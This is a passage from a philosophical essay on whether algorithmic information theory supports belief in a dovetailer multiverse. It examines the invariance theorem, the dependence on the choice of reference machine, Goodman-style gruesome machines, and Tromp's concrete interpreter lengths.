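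A questioner at Deutsch's talk suggested something similar, that physicists find computable laws because those are the laws they look for. Deutsch replied that people had also spent a long time looking for other kinds of explanation, such as the intentions of supernatural beings, and that those never succeeded, while the search for computable laws did. His reply seems right about the phenomena that physics has explained, but this history is weaker evidence about the universe as a whole and no evidence about universes with other laws.

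### From prediction to existence

Wyeth's remaining complaint is that we have reason to trust algorithmic information theory only for prediction. We saw that M_U(x) ≥ w_ν · ν(x) for every semicomputable hypothesis ν. If we score each forecast by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the universal prior's total score is never worse than ν's by more than log2(1/w_ν) bits. For a hypothesis with weight 2^(−100), that limit is 100 bits in total, however many forecasts are made. To conclude from this guarantee that a machine running every program really exists, we need the further premise that a formalism which predicts well also describes what exists, and the guarantee doesn't support that premise. We can prove the guarantee without assuming anything about what exists, so the reasoning isn't circular.

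A stronger argument for Wyeth's position comes from the mathematics of the prior. Suppose one coin lands heads a quarter of the time and another three quarters, and consider three hypotheses: we have the first coin, we have the second, or someone picked one of the two at random. We could give half the weight to each of the first two hypotheses, give all of it to the third, or split it equally among all three. All three weightings give any particular sequence of tosses the same probability, so no record of successful prediction could favor one weighting over another.

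The same happens with the universal prior. M_U is itself semicomputable, so it is one of the hypotheses in its own average. As a hypothesis, it states that our data come from a universal machine with random input. (An observer in a randomly chosen copy within Dai's doubling bank of machines should expect data with the same probabilities.) If this hypothesis has weight w, then

M_U = w · M_U + R,

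where R is the contribution of all the others. So R = (1 − w) · M_U, and if we delete the hypothesis and divide the remaining weights by 1 − w, we get exactly M_U again. We could also raise w to 99 per cent and shrink the other weights to match. None of these changes affects a single prediction. The predictive success of the universal prior therefore can't tell us how probable it is that such a machine is real.

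Dai can reply that he never argued from predictive success. He treats the dovetailer as one hypothesis among others and asks how much credence its simplicity justifies. We already choose between theories that predict the same observations. Most people believe that galaxies continue to exist after they pass out of reach of any telescope, although a theory on which they vanish then would predict everything we see. Someone who accepts only predictive evidence for claims about existence has to give up belief in those galaxies as well as in the multiverse.

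Wyeth is very cautious about claims that a theory describes absolute reality, as opposed to claims that a model works. When Dai asked him for a metaphysical theory that doesn't commit the mind projection fallacy, Wyeth named most forms of theism, though he thinks they are wrong for other reasons. Dai wondered whether theism might commit the fallacy too, since it makes the world the product of an intelligent being. If every theory of ultimate reality looks like a projection, the resemblance can't count against the multiverse in particular.

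Elsewhere, Wyeth gives more specific reasons not to read the formalism literally. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he points out that the universal prior ignores embeddedness, the fact that any predictor of our universe is part of it. So a predictor can have excellent guarantees and still leave out something we all know about the world. *AIXI with general utility functions* concerns AIXI, an idealized agent that plans with the universal prior. Because the prior is a semimeasure, some probability can be missing, and people often read this as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth thinks nobody has adequately justified this reading, and he instead treats the prior as representing a set of probability distributions.

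Deutsch argues that accepting a Great Simulator, his term for a computer that runs our whole world as a program, "entails giving up on explanation in science". The same software can run on any universal computer, whatever its hardware, so if we were software we could never learn the physics of the machine running us. Deutsch compares the idea to a conspiracy theory, but concedes that nobody can prove we aren't software. Being untestable is a good reason to keep an idea out of physics, but it doesn't by itself make the idea improbable. Dai uses the fact that this idea is untestable to argue that our credence in it can't fall.

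### Measures that penalize size or running time

Dai's claim about collections explicitly leaves out measures that penalize size or resources. Such measures exist, so he has to give a reason for leaving them out.

Schmidhuber's speed prior penalizes running time by using the weighted schedule described earlier, in which a program p gets 2^(k−|p|) steps in phase k. Phase k has a weight of 2^(−k), and within it each program that prints the data gets a share of 2^(−|p|). A program that needs t steps first succeeds around phase |p| + log2 t, so its total weight is roughly 2^(−2|p|)/t. Doubling the running time therefore halves the weight. Program length counts twice because each extra bit halves the program's share within a phase and delays its first success by one phase.

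To test the dovetailer, we define its running time as the number of steps before our data first appear anywhere in its output, ignoring the resources needed to find them there. If a program for our universe alone is 1,500 bits long and produces the data in t steps, a dovetailer on the weighted schedule produces them in at most about 2^1501 · t steps. The table uses this upper bound, assumes the dovetailer is 500 bits long, and includes a simpler measure that counts length only once.

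| Weight of a program | Our universe alone | Dovetailer | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−length) | 2^(−1500) | 2^(−500) | 2^1000 to 1 for the dovetailer |
| 2^(−length) / time | 2^(−1500) / t | 2^(−2001) / t | 2^501 to 1 against it |
| Speed prior, 2^(−2 × length) / time | 2^(−3000) / t | 2^(−2501) / t | 2^499 to 1 for it |

If length and time each count once, the extra time the dovetailer takes to reach our universe cancels everything it saved in length. It ends up behind by its own length plus one bit, however complex our universe is. Under the speed prior it keeps about half of its advantage, so it would win whenever the program for our universe was more than about twice as long as the dovetailer. But the speed prior scores only programs whose output begins with the data. A dovetailer would need an extra routine to pick the data out, and that routine might be long enough to reverse the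 result.

Penalizing running time also brings back Deutsch's question about which theory of computation to use, and his comparison of classical and quantum computers applies here. A direct classical simulation of 300 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, must track 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90. A quantum computer can do the same job with resources that grow only as a power of the system's size. The ratio between the two has no fixed limit, so anyone who penalizes time has to say which kind of computer the time is measured on, and measuring it on a classical one heavily penalizes quantum physics. A participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* made a similar point about an induction method that considers only programs below some limit on running time. He argued that such a limit would usually exclude our own universe because it is so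 inefficient to compute. The method might still predict well, but with programs that don't correspond to scientific hypotheses.

Philosophers have an older principle, associated with William of Ockham, that we shouldn't posit more entities than we need. If entities are individual things, a dovetailed universe does about as badly as possible, since it contains infinitely many worlds. But an infinite universe with a single set of laws also contains infinitely many things, so counting them can't separate the two. Counting individual things would also favor a universe that ends at the edge of what we can see. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, have therefore wanted to minimize only the number of kinds of thing. The result then depends on whether we count the dovetailer, which is a single kind of process, or its outputs, which contain every kind of matter that a program can describe.

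A milder penalty adds one bit each time the number of things doubles. The penalty is 266 bits for the observable universe, with about 10^80 atoms, and infinite for any infinite collection. A dovetailer that stops after reaching our universe would be finite, but if we count its steps as the things it contains, its penalty is at least 1,500 bits in our illustration. So a formal measure can meet Dai's challenge and still allow for a universe as large as the one we see. But this measure rules out infinite space, which many cosmologists take seriously.

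Dai's remark about waste is some evidence against even this penalty. A universe with only one star and its planets would have about 10^57 atoms, and its penalty would be 76 bits smaller than ours. If its laws were equally short, the prior would favor it over ours by 2^76 to one. We find ourselves in the larger universe, which counts against the penalty unless limiting a universe to one star adds at least 76 bits to its laws. Nobody knows how many bits that would add. But the argument rests on an observation about the world, the kind of support from outside algorithmic information theory that Wyeth had asked for.

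## The reply from the invariance theorem, and its limits

Critics object that the dovetailer's length depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. Its defenders usually reply with the invariance theorem, which limits how much an object's complexity can differ between any two universal machines. But the limit depends on which two machines we compare, and we can make it as large as we like by choosing a strange enough machine.

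### The theorem and its proof

Let U be a universal machine, V any machine, and v the translation string that makes U imitate V, so that U(vp) = V(p) for every p. Then for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|,

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−|v|) · M_V(x).

For the first inequality, let p be the shortest program that makes V print x, so p has K_V(x) bits. On input vp, U also prints x, and vp has |v| + K_V(x) bits. The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that.

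The second follows from the earlier argument about coin flips. The flips spell out v with probability 2^(−|v|), and U then processes the remaining flips as V would. This contributes 2^(−|v|) M_V(x) to M_U(x), and any other ways U can produce x only add to it.

If V is also universal, some string u makes V imitate U, and the same argument works in the other direction. Suppose v has 300 bits and u has 200. If a string's shortest program on V has 10,000 bits, its shortest program on U has between 9,800 and 10,300 bits. The strings u and v stay the same whatever string we measure.

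Ray Solomonoff had the idea first. The abstract of his *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) lists among its topics how far his models are independent of "the exact nature of the Turing machine used". *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) credits Solomonoff's paper with essentially the result above. Solomonoff called v the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other. *Solomonoff induction* notes that his presentation wasn't fully rigorous and that Leonid Levin later made the framework precise.

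Andrei Kolmogorov published the result for complexity in Russian in 1965. The English version, *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968), calls it the "fundamental theorem". His proof starts from a numbered list of all computable functions and a universal function that can evaluate any of them given its number. A program for the universal method is a pair (n, q), where n is the number of a function and q is a program for that function. He assumes a way of writing pairs in which the pair is longer than q by an amount that depends only on n, and this amount is the constant in the theorem.

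Kolmogorov intended the theorem for quantities of information so large that the constant is negligible. He wrote that it is meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about 1100. The text of *War and Peace* is long enough for the question to make sense, but a dovetailer may be too short. If physicists are right to hope for laws that fit on a page, the programs in this dispute are much shorter than a novel.

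Bauwens and colleagues distinguish results that survive any bounded change in the complexity function from those that don't. For example, there is a constant c such that, for every n, some string of length n has complexity at least n − c. This remains true if we change the machine, though c may differ. The claim that the dovetailer is simpler than our universe compares two fixed objects, so a bounded change can reverse it. Bauwens and colleagues remark that if everyone agreed on a single programming language, "x is simpler than y" would acquire an objective, though somewhat arbitrary, meaning.

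Small differences in program length also matter more for probability than for complexity. If the complexity of an incompressible million-bit string differs by 300 bits between two reference machines, that is a difference of only about 0.03 per cent, but it changes the string's probability under the universal prior by a factor of about 2^300.

### Dovetailers inside dovetailers

Every universal machine has its own dovetailer, which runs all the programs for that machine, although we have so far written of "the" dovetailer. The theorem can help defenders only if it establishes what happens to dovetailers when the reference machine changes.

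Let d be the program on V that dovetails all programs for V, and suppose it has 450 bits. On U, the input vd runs the same computation, and it has 750 bits if v has 300. U also has its own dovetailer, which we have been assuming takes 500 bits. So if the translation strings are only a few hundred bits long, users of U and users of V will agree that some program of well under a thousand bits runs everything.

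They will also agree about what "everything" includes. U's dovetailer runs every input to U, including every input that begins with v, so it carries out every computation that V can carry out. One of those inputs is vd, so V's whole dovetailer runs inside U's. By the same argument, U's dovetailer runs inside V's. The nesting continues without end, and any history that occurs in one dovetailer also occurs in the other.

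The choice of machine can still change how much weight each history has. Imagine a bank of machines that runs all inputs, as in Dai's example, and let the weight of a history h be the share of inputs that print it. This share is M_U(h) on U and M_V(h) on V. By the second inequality, M_U(h) lies between 2^(−|v|) and 2^(|u|) times M_V(h). Switching from V to U may therefore raise one history's weight by a factor of up to 2^(|u|) and lower another's by a factor of up to 2^(|v|), so the odds between them can change by a factor of up to 2^(|u|+|v|).

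With the lengths above, that is 2^500. Suppose that the shortest programs for worlds A and B take 1,000 and 1,010 bits on U, and that we can treat each world's weight as the weight of its shortest program. Then A has 1,024 times the weight of B. On V, the theorem allows A to take as many as 1,200 bits and B as few as 710, so B could have 2^490 times the weight of A. Users of U and V could therefore agree about which worlds the dovetailer runs and still have opposite expectations about which of the two they live in.

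Each dovetailer contains the other, but this barely moves the weights towards a compromise. The program vd accounts for only 2^(−750) of the inputs to U, so the copies of V's dovetailer inside U's have almost no effect on the total.

The preference for orderly worlds over noise depends much less on the choice of machine. A history containing 10^100 bits of true noise will be far more complex on both machines than one with a 2,000-bit program, since 500 bits is negligible compared with 10^100. The theorem therefore preserves the reason for preferring the dovetailer to a list of all strings, which was that programs produce regular histories more often than irregular ones. It doesn't settle which regular history we should expect, unless the translation strings are shorter than the differences in complexity between the candidates.

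### A machine that makes any chosen world cheap

The contrived machine that reversed the odds in the earlier illustration combined two devices, and their effects are easier to see separately.

Start with any universal machine U and any string x, finite or endless. Let U′ be a machine that prints x if the first bit of its input is 1. If the first bit is 0, it runs the rest of the input on U:

U′(1) = x,

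U′(0p) = U(p).

U′ is universal, because putting a 0 in front of any translation string for U gives one for U′. On U′, the string x takes one bit to describe, and every other string takes one bit more than it did on U. If x is the history of our universe, then our universe is about as simple on U′ as anything can be.

This also works if physics involves chance. Let T be a machine that turns coin flips into histories with the probabilities our laws give them, and let U′(1q) = T(q). A particular history still needs the bits that record its chance events, but the laws get half of the total prior weight.

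None of this contradicts the theorem. To imitate U′ on U, we need a string w with U(wq) = U′(q) for every q. If q is the single bit 1, then w1 makes U print x, so w must have at least K_U(x) − 1 bits. The translation string w contains the information we saved by using U′. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a programming language in which the command "print j" prints a very long string. If someone compiles the program to assembly language, which is close to the computer's own instructions, the code has to contain the whole string.

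For each pair of machines, the theorem gives one constant that works for every x. No single constant works for every pair, so someone who chooses the machine after choosing x can make the constant as large as x requires. The phrase "up to a constant" hides this dependence on the machines because it mentions neither of them.

Rathmanner and Hutter call such cases a "philosophical nuisance" because they arise only on machines designed with x in mind. They compare U′ with a computer whose hardware contains some arbitrary long number. This is a fair description of U′, but it relies on a judgment about what is natural, not on the theorem. The assembly example has the same limitation, because it exposes the trick only if we already accept assembly language as the standard. A user of U′ could reply that U is the language with a needlessly long way of writing x.

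Defenders of the dovetailer can use the device as well. If U′(1) runs the dovetailer, the dovetailer takes one bit to specify and our universe takes 1,501. So universality, the only condition the theorem places on the reference machine, doesn't determine which of any two particular hypotheses is simpler.

### A machine on which every dovetailer is long

The other device puts a price on universal computation itself. The machine below is an original illustration and doesn't come from the literature.

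Let W be a machine with two modes. If its input begins with 1, W reads the rest as the description of a finite automaton and runs it. A finite automaton here is a table with a fixed number of states that gives, for each state, one bit to print and the state to enter next. If the input begins with n zeros, W runs the rest on U. On all other inputs, it prints nothing.

W is universal, because we can put n zeros in front of any translation string for U. A finite automaton isn't universal, since it has no tape and must eventually return to an earlier state. It then repeats itself forever, so inputs that begin with 1 produce only worlds that end in a loop.

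Such worlds can have very short programs on W. An automaton that alternates between 0 and 1 needs two states. Writing the number of states in the simplest self-delimiting code takes five bits. Each state then takes two bits, one for what it prints and one for the state that follows, so the two states take four. With the initial 1, the program is ten bits long, whatever the value of n.

A dovetailer can't use this mode, because new programs with ever longer numbers keep appearing in its record and the record never settles into a loop. Every dovetailer, whichever machine's programs it runs, is therefore exactly n bits longer on W than on U. If n is a million, no program shorter than a million bits runs everything on W. Ordinary machines have a short dovetailer, but not all universal machines do.

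W requires n extra bits for universal computation, as critics of the dovetailer might want, but our universe needs those bits too unless n is enormous. Our universe contains computers, so a program for it must be able to do what they do. Even a single counter with 300 binary digits passes through 2^300 states before it repeats, and an automaton that printed the counter's history would need a separate row in its table for each state. Unless n is larger than 2^300, the shortest program for a world with such computers begins with n zeros and runs on U. The programs for our universe and the dovetailer are then both n bits longer on W than on U, so the odds between them don't change.

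The table compares the machines using the same invented lengths as before, 500 bits for the dovetailer and 1,500 for our universe on U, and assumes 30 bits for the alternating world. n is 1,000 in the rows with zeros.

| Reference machine | Dovetailer | Our universe alone | Alternating world | Odds between dovetailer and our universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 500 | 1,500 | 30 | 2^1000 to 1 for the dovetailer |
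| U′, where 1 prints our universe | 501 | 1 | 31 | 2^500 to 1 against it |
| U′, where 1 runs the dovetailer | 1 | 1,501 | 31 | 2^1500 to 1 for it |
| W | 1,500 | 2,500 | 10 | 2^1000 to 1 for it |
| 1 prints our universe, 1,000 zeros run U | 1,500 | 1 | 1,030 | 2^1499 to 1 against it |

The comparison between U and W weakens one version of the circularity charge, that the dovetailer is favored only because the reference machine can already run every program without extra bits. On W, universal computation takes n extra bits, and n can be as large as we like, yet the dovetailer keeps its whole advantage over our universe. It becomes less probable only relative to worlds too simple to contain a computer, and we can't live in one of those. A machine can reverse the odds only by treating our universe and the dovetailer differently, as the machine in the last row does by running our universe without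 the n zeros.

We also can't identify the contrived machine by asking which of two machines is harder to imitate. U′ is harder to imitate than U, since U′ needs one extra bit to imitate U, while U needs at least 1,499 bits to imitate the U′ that prints our universe. But W is easier to imitate than U. W needs n zeros to imitate U, while U can imitate W with a short program that counts zeros and runs automata, provided n has a short description.

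In a proof about definitions, Bauwens and colleagues use a device like the n zeros. They call a machine optimal if its complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Every universal machine is optimal, but an optimal machine that accepts only programs of even length isn't universal. Universality is the stricter requirement, so one might hope it would exclude some odd measures of complexity.

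Requiring strict universality doesn't exclude any optimal machine's complexity function. Given an optimal machine, they choose a number d so large that none of its shortest programs begins with d zeros. Such a d exists because a program that begins with a long run of zeros has a shorter description, so a shorter program would produce the same output. They can then install a universal machine behind the d zeros, which makes the result universal in the strict sense without changing the complexity of any string. They also mention that some universal machines give every string an even complexity and others give every string an odd one, so no string has the same complexity on a machine of the first kind as on one of the second.

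### Grue emeralds and gruesome machines

Philosophers knew of this difficulty before anyone applied it to Turing machines. In 1955 Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue" for things that are either green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second hypothesis predicts that the next emerald will be blue.

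Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" is more complicated because it mentions two colors and the time of observation. But let "bleen" mean blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if already observed and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word with a complicated definition.

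Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies this to the universal prior. Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. In Python, a two-line loop prints zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and a second loop. So one expects the universal prior to predict another zero. But Neth points out that some universal machines are "gruesome": on them, ten zeros followed by ones is a simpler sequence than zeros throughout, because different machines start with different primitive operations.

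The first device gives us a gruesome machine at once. Let G print ten zeros followed by endless ones if its input is 1, and let G(0p) = U(p). After ten zeros, half of all inputs to G belong to the hypothesis that ones come next. The other half run U, and they matter only if they also printed ten zeros. If M_U gives ten zeros a probability of 1/16, then on G the probability that the next bit is a 1 is at least

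(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 · 1/16) = 16/17,

or about 94 per cent.

The translation strings between U and G are short. G imitates U with one extra bit. To imitate G, U needs a program that prints ten zeros and then ones, plus a few instructions for reading the first bit. So U and G may differ by only a few dozen bits and still assign high probability to opposite predictions. For hypotheses as simple as "always green", a small constant is enough to reverse the prediction, though critics of the universal prior often point to machines with absurdly large constants.

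If the next bit is 0, the built-in hypothesis is refuted, and from then on G makes the same predictions as U. But a different gruesome machine predicts the switch after a million zeros. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short string of data and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. They expect longer data to remove the problem, but whether it does is a separate question from the theorem's bound on lengths.

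Fixing the machine doesn't fully solve the riddle either because, as Neth notes, predictions also depend on how we encode the world as bits. If we write 0 for each green emerald and 1 for each blue one, the all-green hypothesis is a string of zeros. If we write 0 for grue and 1 for bleen, the same hypothesis is zeros up to the present and ones afterwards. The same machine will then favor green emeralds on one encoding and grue emeralds on the other.

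Goodman's riddle and the dispute over the dovetailer have the same structure. In each, two hypotheses fit the data, and someone prefers one because it is simpler. An opponent can always describe a language in which the other is simpler. Neth concludes that, unless we have a principled reason to prefer natural machines to gruesome ones, the framework gives us no reason to expect another zero. By the same reasoning, it gives us no reason to prefer the dovetailer to a single universe. But few people respond to Goodman by giving up the belief that the next emerald will be green. They take the riddle to show that some languages are better than others for induction, even if nobody can say exactly why, and a defender of the dovetailer can make the same claim about machines.

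### What the theorem can do for the charge of circularity

Wyeth objected to the choice of machine because the dovetailer is short only relative to a standard that its defenders never justified. The theorem doesn't justify the standard, but it reduces how much they have to justify. If the dovetailer is 1,000 bits shorter than our universe on U, then on V it is still shorter by at least 1,000 − |u| − |v| bits. So instead of showing that U is the one correct machine, defenders only need to show that every reasonable machine is close enough to U for the two translation strings to total less than 1,000 bits.

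The bound can't be improved much in general. On the machine in the last row of the table, the comparison shifts by 2,499 bits, from 1,000 in favor of the dovetailer to 1,499 against it. Imitating U on that machine takes 1,000 zeros, and imitating that machine on U takes at least 1,499 bits, so the translation strings total at least 2,499 bits.

How much this helps depends on the size of the dovetailer's lead. If our universe contains true noise and we require a program to print our exact history, the lead may be something like Tegmark's 10^100 bits. Only a machine with much of that history built in could reverse that lead, and few people would call such a machine reasonable. If the noise is pseudorandom and the laws are short, the lead might be 50 bits or zero. Kolmogorov expected reasonable methods of programming to differ by hundreds of bits, which would be enough to decide the matter either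 way. He also doubted that anyone could remove the constant without "explicit arbitrariness".

So the objection to the choice of machine depends on which machines are reasonable and how far apart they are. The invariance theorem can't settle this, because it applies equally to all universal machines, including U′, W and G.

The theorem doesn't answer Deutsch's objection to any use of computation as the measure, as the example of the halting oracle showed. The proof relies on a string that makes one machine imitate another, and no string can make an ordinary computer imitate one with a halting oracle. Vitányi writes that complexity acquires an "asymptotically universal and absolute character" through Church's thesis and the ability of universal machines to simulate one another. But appealing to the thesis here assumes an answer to Deutsch's question.

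The theorem also doesn't help with Wyeth's doubt about inferring existence from prediction. People who use U and people who use V could agree exactly on the dovetailer's length and still have no reason to think that the dovetailer exists.

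## The search for a natural reference machine

Kolmogorov, and later Rathmanner and Hutter, held that some machines have no particular object or prediction built in, and that the choice among these natural machines matters little. If so, defenders of the dovetailer can count its bits on any natural machine. But this works only if the translation strings between natural machines are short enough, and defenders also need a criterion of naturalness that goes beyond what programmers are used to.

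### Translation constants in practice

Kolmogorov guessed that complexity estimates made with different reasonable reference machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That is precise enough for measuring the complexity of a novel, but not for computing the odds between two hypotheses, which a difference of 300 bits changes by a factor of about 2 × 10^90.

Leonid Levin raised this problem in 1977, as Bauwens and colleagues recount. When complexity appears in an exponent, as it often does, Levin thought a constant was acceptable only if it was measured in tens of bits. He would have liked to reduce it to a few bits, but that required a much more explicit idea of naturalness than anyone had. He constructed a specific measure of complexity, which apparently nobody ever used, and guessed that it would differ from other natural measures by a few hundred bits at most, or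 by several tens of bits in its best version.

The choice of reference machine can determine whether we conclude that a coin is unfair. Every sequence of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has the same probability, 2^(−1000), but 1,000 tails in a row convinces us that something is wrong because the sequence is simple. Bauwens and colleagues therefore multiply the probability of a result by 2^C, where C is its complexity, since about 2^C other results are at least as simple and would also have struck us. If a sequence has a complexity of 970 bits, its corrected probability is 2^(−30), about one in a billion, and we reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. On a machine on which the same sequence has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the corrected probability is 1 and we have no evidence against the hypothesis. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using a specific complexity function to set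 a standard of statistical proof for courts.

John Tromp designed languages in which constants like these are small enough to count. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) uses two systems, the lambda calculus and combinatory logic, in which every program is a function that takes other functions as input. In the lambda calculus, 00 begins a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of ones followed by a zero refers to an input. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010. Combinatory logic has no variables, and an interpreter for it written in combinatory logic takes 425 bits. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a 232-bit interpreter for the lambda calculus.

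Tromp also calculated constants that textbooks leave unspecified. One theorem bounds the length of a joint description of x and y by the length of a description of x, plus the length of a description of y given x's shortest program, plus a constant. Bauwens and colleagues report a constant of 1,876 bits for the combinator machine, and Tromp's lambda version lowers it to 657. These are upper bounds on the extra bits needed to join two descriptions. But a hypothesis about the world often has two parts, such as laws and an initial state, and 1,876 bits is more than we have been assuming for a description of our whole universe.

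Programmers have written interpreters to translate between some languages. Tromp's interpreter for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight one-character commands, takes 829 bits. An entry in the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, runs Tromp's language in 650 bytes (5,200 bits). The programmer Justine (2022) does the same in 383 bytes (3,064 bits) of machine code for ordinary processors. For everyday programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues offer only a rough analogy. An interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes on old 8-bit computers, which suggests constants between 10^4 and 10^5 bits.

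| Quantity | Bits | Factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's hope for natural measures | tens, say 30 | 10^9 |
| Tromp's lambda interpreter, in its own language | 232 | 7 × 10^69 |
| Kolmogorov's guess | hundreds, say 300 | 2 × 10^90 |
| Tromp's universal combinator | 425 | 9 × 10^127 |
| Joining two descriptions, lambda version | 657 | 6 × 10^197 |
| Brainfuck on Tromp's machine | 829 | 4 × 10^249 |
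| Joining two descriptions, combinator version | 1,876 | 5 × 10^564 |
| Tromp's language in machine code | 3,064 | 2 × 10^922 |
| Tromp's language in C | 5,200 | 2 × 10^1565 |
| Everyday programming languages | 10^4 to 10^5 | 10^3010 to 10^30103 |

Someone may find shorter interpreters, so the measured lengths are upper bounds. They also cover only one direction of translation, while changing the reference machine can shift the log odds between two hypotheses by up to the sum of the interpreter lengths in both directions. Tromp leaves it to others to write the reverse interpreter, which would run his language in Brainfuck.

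Kolmogorov's guess looks about right for languages designed to be small, but much too low for the languages most people use. None of these constants could reverse a lead of 10^100 bits from true noise, but two translation strings of the lengths in the lower half of the table could reverse the 1,000-bit lead in our running illustration. So the choice among natural machines matters little only if the universe is noisy.

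### The length of an actual dovetailer

We have been assuming that a dovetailer takes 500 bits. Tromp's published programs allow a better guess, though the estimate below is our own.

The largest part of a dovetailer is the routine that runs other programs. Tromp's 232-bit interpreter is the shortest candidate. It turns a program into a function and hands that function to the underlying machine, which works on it until it produces output, but a dovetailer has to interrupt programs that might never produce any. The 829-bit Brainfuck interpreter is a more realistic model because Brainfuck programs change a tape one command at a time, so it is clear what counts as a step.

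The dovetailer also needs to list all programs, keep track of which one runs next, and label the output. We can estimate the length of such routines from Tromp's 167-bit program that prints an endless string marking which numbers are prime. If making the short interpreter pause added almost no bits, and one routine of that length did everything else, the dovetailer would take about 400 bits. With the Brainfuck interpreter and three such routines, it would take about 1,330. So a dovetailer on Tromp's machine probably takes between 400 and 1,300 bits, and our assumed 500 is near the optimistic end.

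Tromp comes close to needing a dovetailing program when he proves the converse of the theorem about joining descriptions, because the proof simulates infinitely many programs "in dovetailing fashion". He gives a constant of 657 for the easy half of the theorem but leaves the constant for the converse unspecified.

We have no comparable program to analyze for our universe. The standard model of particle physics contains nineteen numbers that physicists have had to measure, not counting neutrino masses. At six decimal digits each, they take about 380 bits, and a program would also have to encode the laws and the initial state. If no short formula generates those numbers, a program for a noiseless universe like ours is probably at least as long as the shortest dovetailer in this range. But the dovetailer would be shorter by perhaps hundreds of bits, and the table shows that a change of language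 can add that many.

### Stricter requirements and tailored machines

As we saw, requiring the reference machine to be strictly universal, and not merely optimal, excludes no complexity function in the ordinary case, so the functions defined by contrived machines remain. Bauwens and colleagues prove the same for programs that mark their own end and for most versions of conditional complexity, the number of bits needed to produce x given y. The question remains open for one version, in which the machine must give the same output however many extra bits follow a complete program.

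Requiring a universal machine, rather than just an optimal one, does affect the probabilities that the odds depend on. In an example that Bauwens and colleagues credit to J. Miller, we add up 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print a given string x and halt. The total always has random binary digits on a universal machine, but on a suitable optimal machine it is exactly half of 2^(−K(x)), which has a single 1 in binary. Still, the totals on any two optimal machines agree up to a constant factor, and requiring universality doesn't make this factor small. We therefore can't use the requirement to determine whether the dovetailer or a single universe has the better odds.

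We might instead look for the machine that gives the smallest constants in important theorems. Bauwens and colleagues show how to design a machine for this purpose. They start from any optimal machine and reserve a different ten-bit code for each operation they want to encode briefly, such as swapping the two members of a pair. One further code runs the original machine, so no description becomes more than ten bits longer. There are 1,024 ten-bit codes, more than enough for a hundred or so chosen operations.

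Reserving short codes works as well for physics as for the mathematics of a particular proof. If a committee reserved one ten-bit code for a dovetailer and another for the laws of our universe with its initial state, the 1,000-bit lead in our illustration would disappear. Every other program would be at most ten bits longer. Small constants therefore show that someone adapted the machine to a purpose, and are poor evidence that it is unbiased. The same applies to the new machines in *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT*, which are meant to allow theorems with specific numbers instead of unspecified constants.

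Another possible criterion is physical size, with a natural machine being one we could build from few parts. Justine's program is short partly because it relies on a processor with a very large number of transistors. A small physical device also relies on the laws and constants of our universe without having to encode them, while a program has to contain them. If we called a machine natural because our physics makes it easy to build, the standard would again depend on physics, which is what Deutsch warned about.

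### Closeness to a trusted machine

Jan Leike's doctoral thesis discusses a more common proposal, which is to choose a machine we trust and accept another machine only if the trusted one can simulate it with a short translation string. This limits how much anyone can gain by designing a machine around a favorite hypothesis. We can also require a short string in the other direction.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, objects that this "just pushes the choice" to the trusted machine, since we still have to say why we trust that one. He also lists the translation lengths for three machines he designed to make a learning agent behave badly. One of them can imitate the ordinary machine with no extra bits. To imitate it in return, the ordinary machine needs roughly a description of itself and of the axioms of arithmetic. On Tromp's machine, the description of itself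 takes at most 232 bits. A limit of several hundred bits might well let the bad machine through, while a limit of a few dozen would exclude most pairs of languages that anyone uses. We also saw that a machine that expects ones after ten zeros can be only a few dozen bits away from an ordinary one.

A defender could answer that moving the choice is still progress if every candidate for the trusted machine gives similar results. Translation strings can be chained, so if A imitates B with 300 bits and B imitates C with 400, A imitates C with at most 700. If the languages people have invented independently are all within about 1,000 bits of each other, they form a cluster, and any machine close to one is fairly close to them all. The machine that prints our universe when it reads a single 1 is far outside the cluster if our universe takes much more than 1,000 bits to describe. But contrived machines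 form equally tight clusters of their own, so this closeness isn't a reason to trust the cluster of invented languages.

### A random walk among machines

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tries to avoid choosing a trusted machine at all. He compares an ordinary machine, U_nice, with a contrived one, U_bad. On input 0, U_bad prints a particular string of a million random bits, and after a 1 it runs U_nice. U_bad can imitate U_nice with one extra bit, but U_nice needs about a million to imitate U_bad. Müller reasons that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, so he proposes weighting each machine by how often other machines end up imitating it.

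He makes this precise with a random walk. A machine that has already read some bits responds to the rest of its input as some machine would that is just starting. After reading a 1, for example, U_bad behaves exactly like U_nice. The walk follows these rules:

1. Start at any universal machine.
2. Find the machine it becomes after reading a 0 and the machine it becomes after reading a 1. At least one of them is universal.
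3. If both are universal, let a fair coin choose between them. If only one is, move to that one.
4. Repeat from the new machine.

Suppose that in the long run the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, wherever it started. Those shares would be natural weights for the machines. We could then average the priors of all universal machines using these weights and get a prior that doesn't depend on any one of them.

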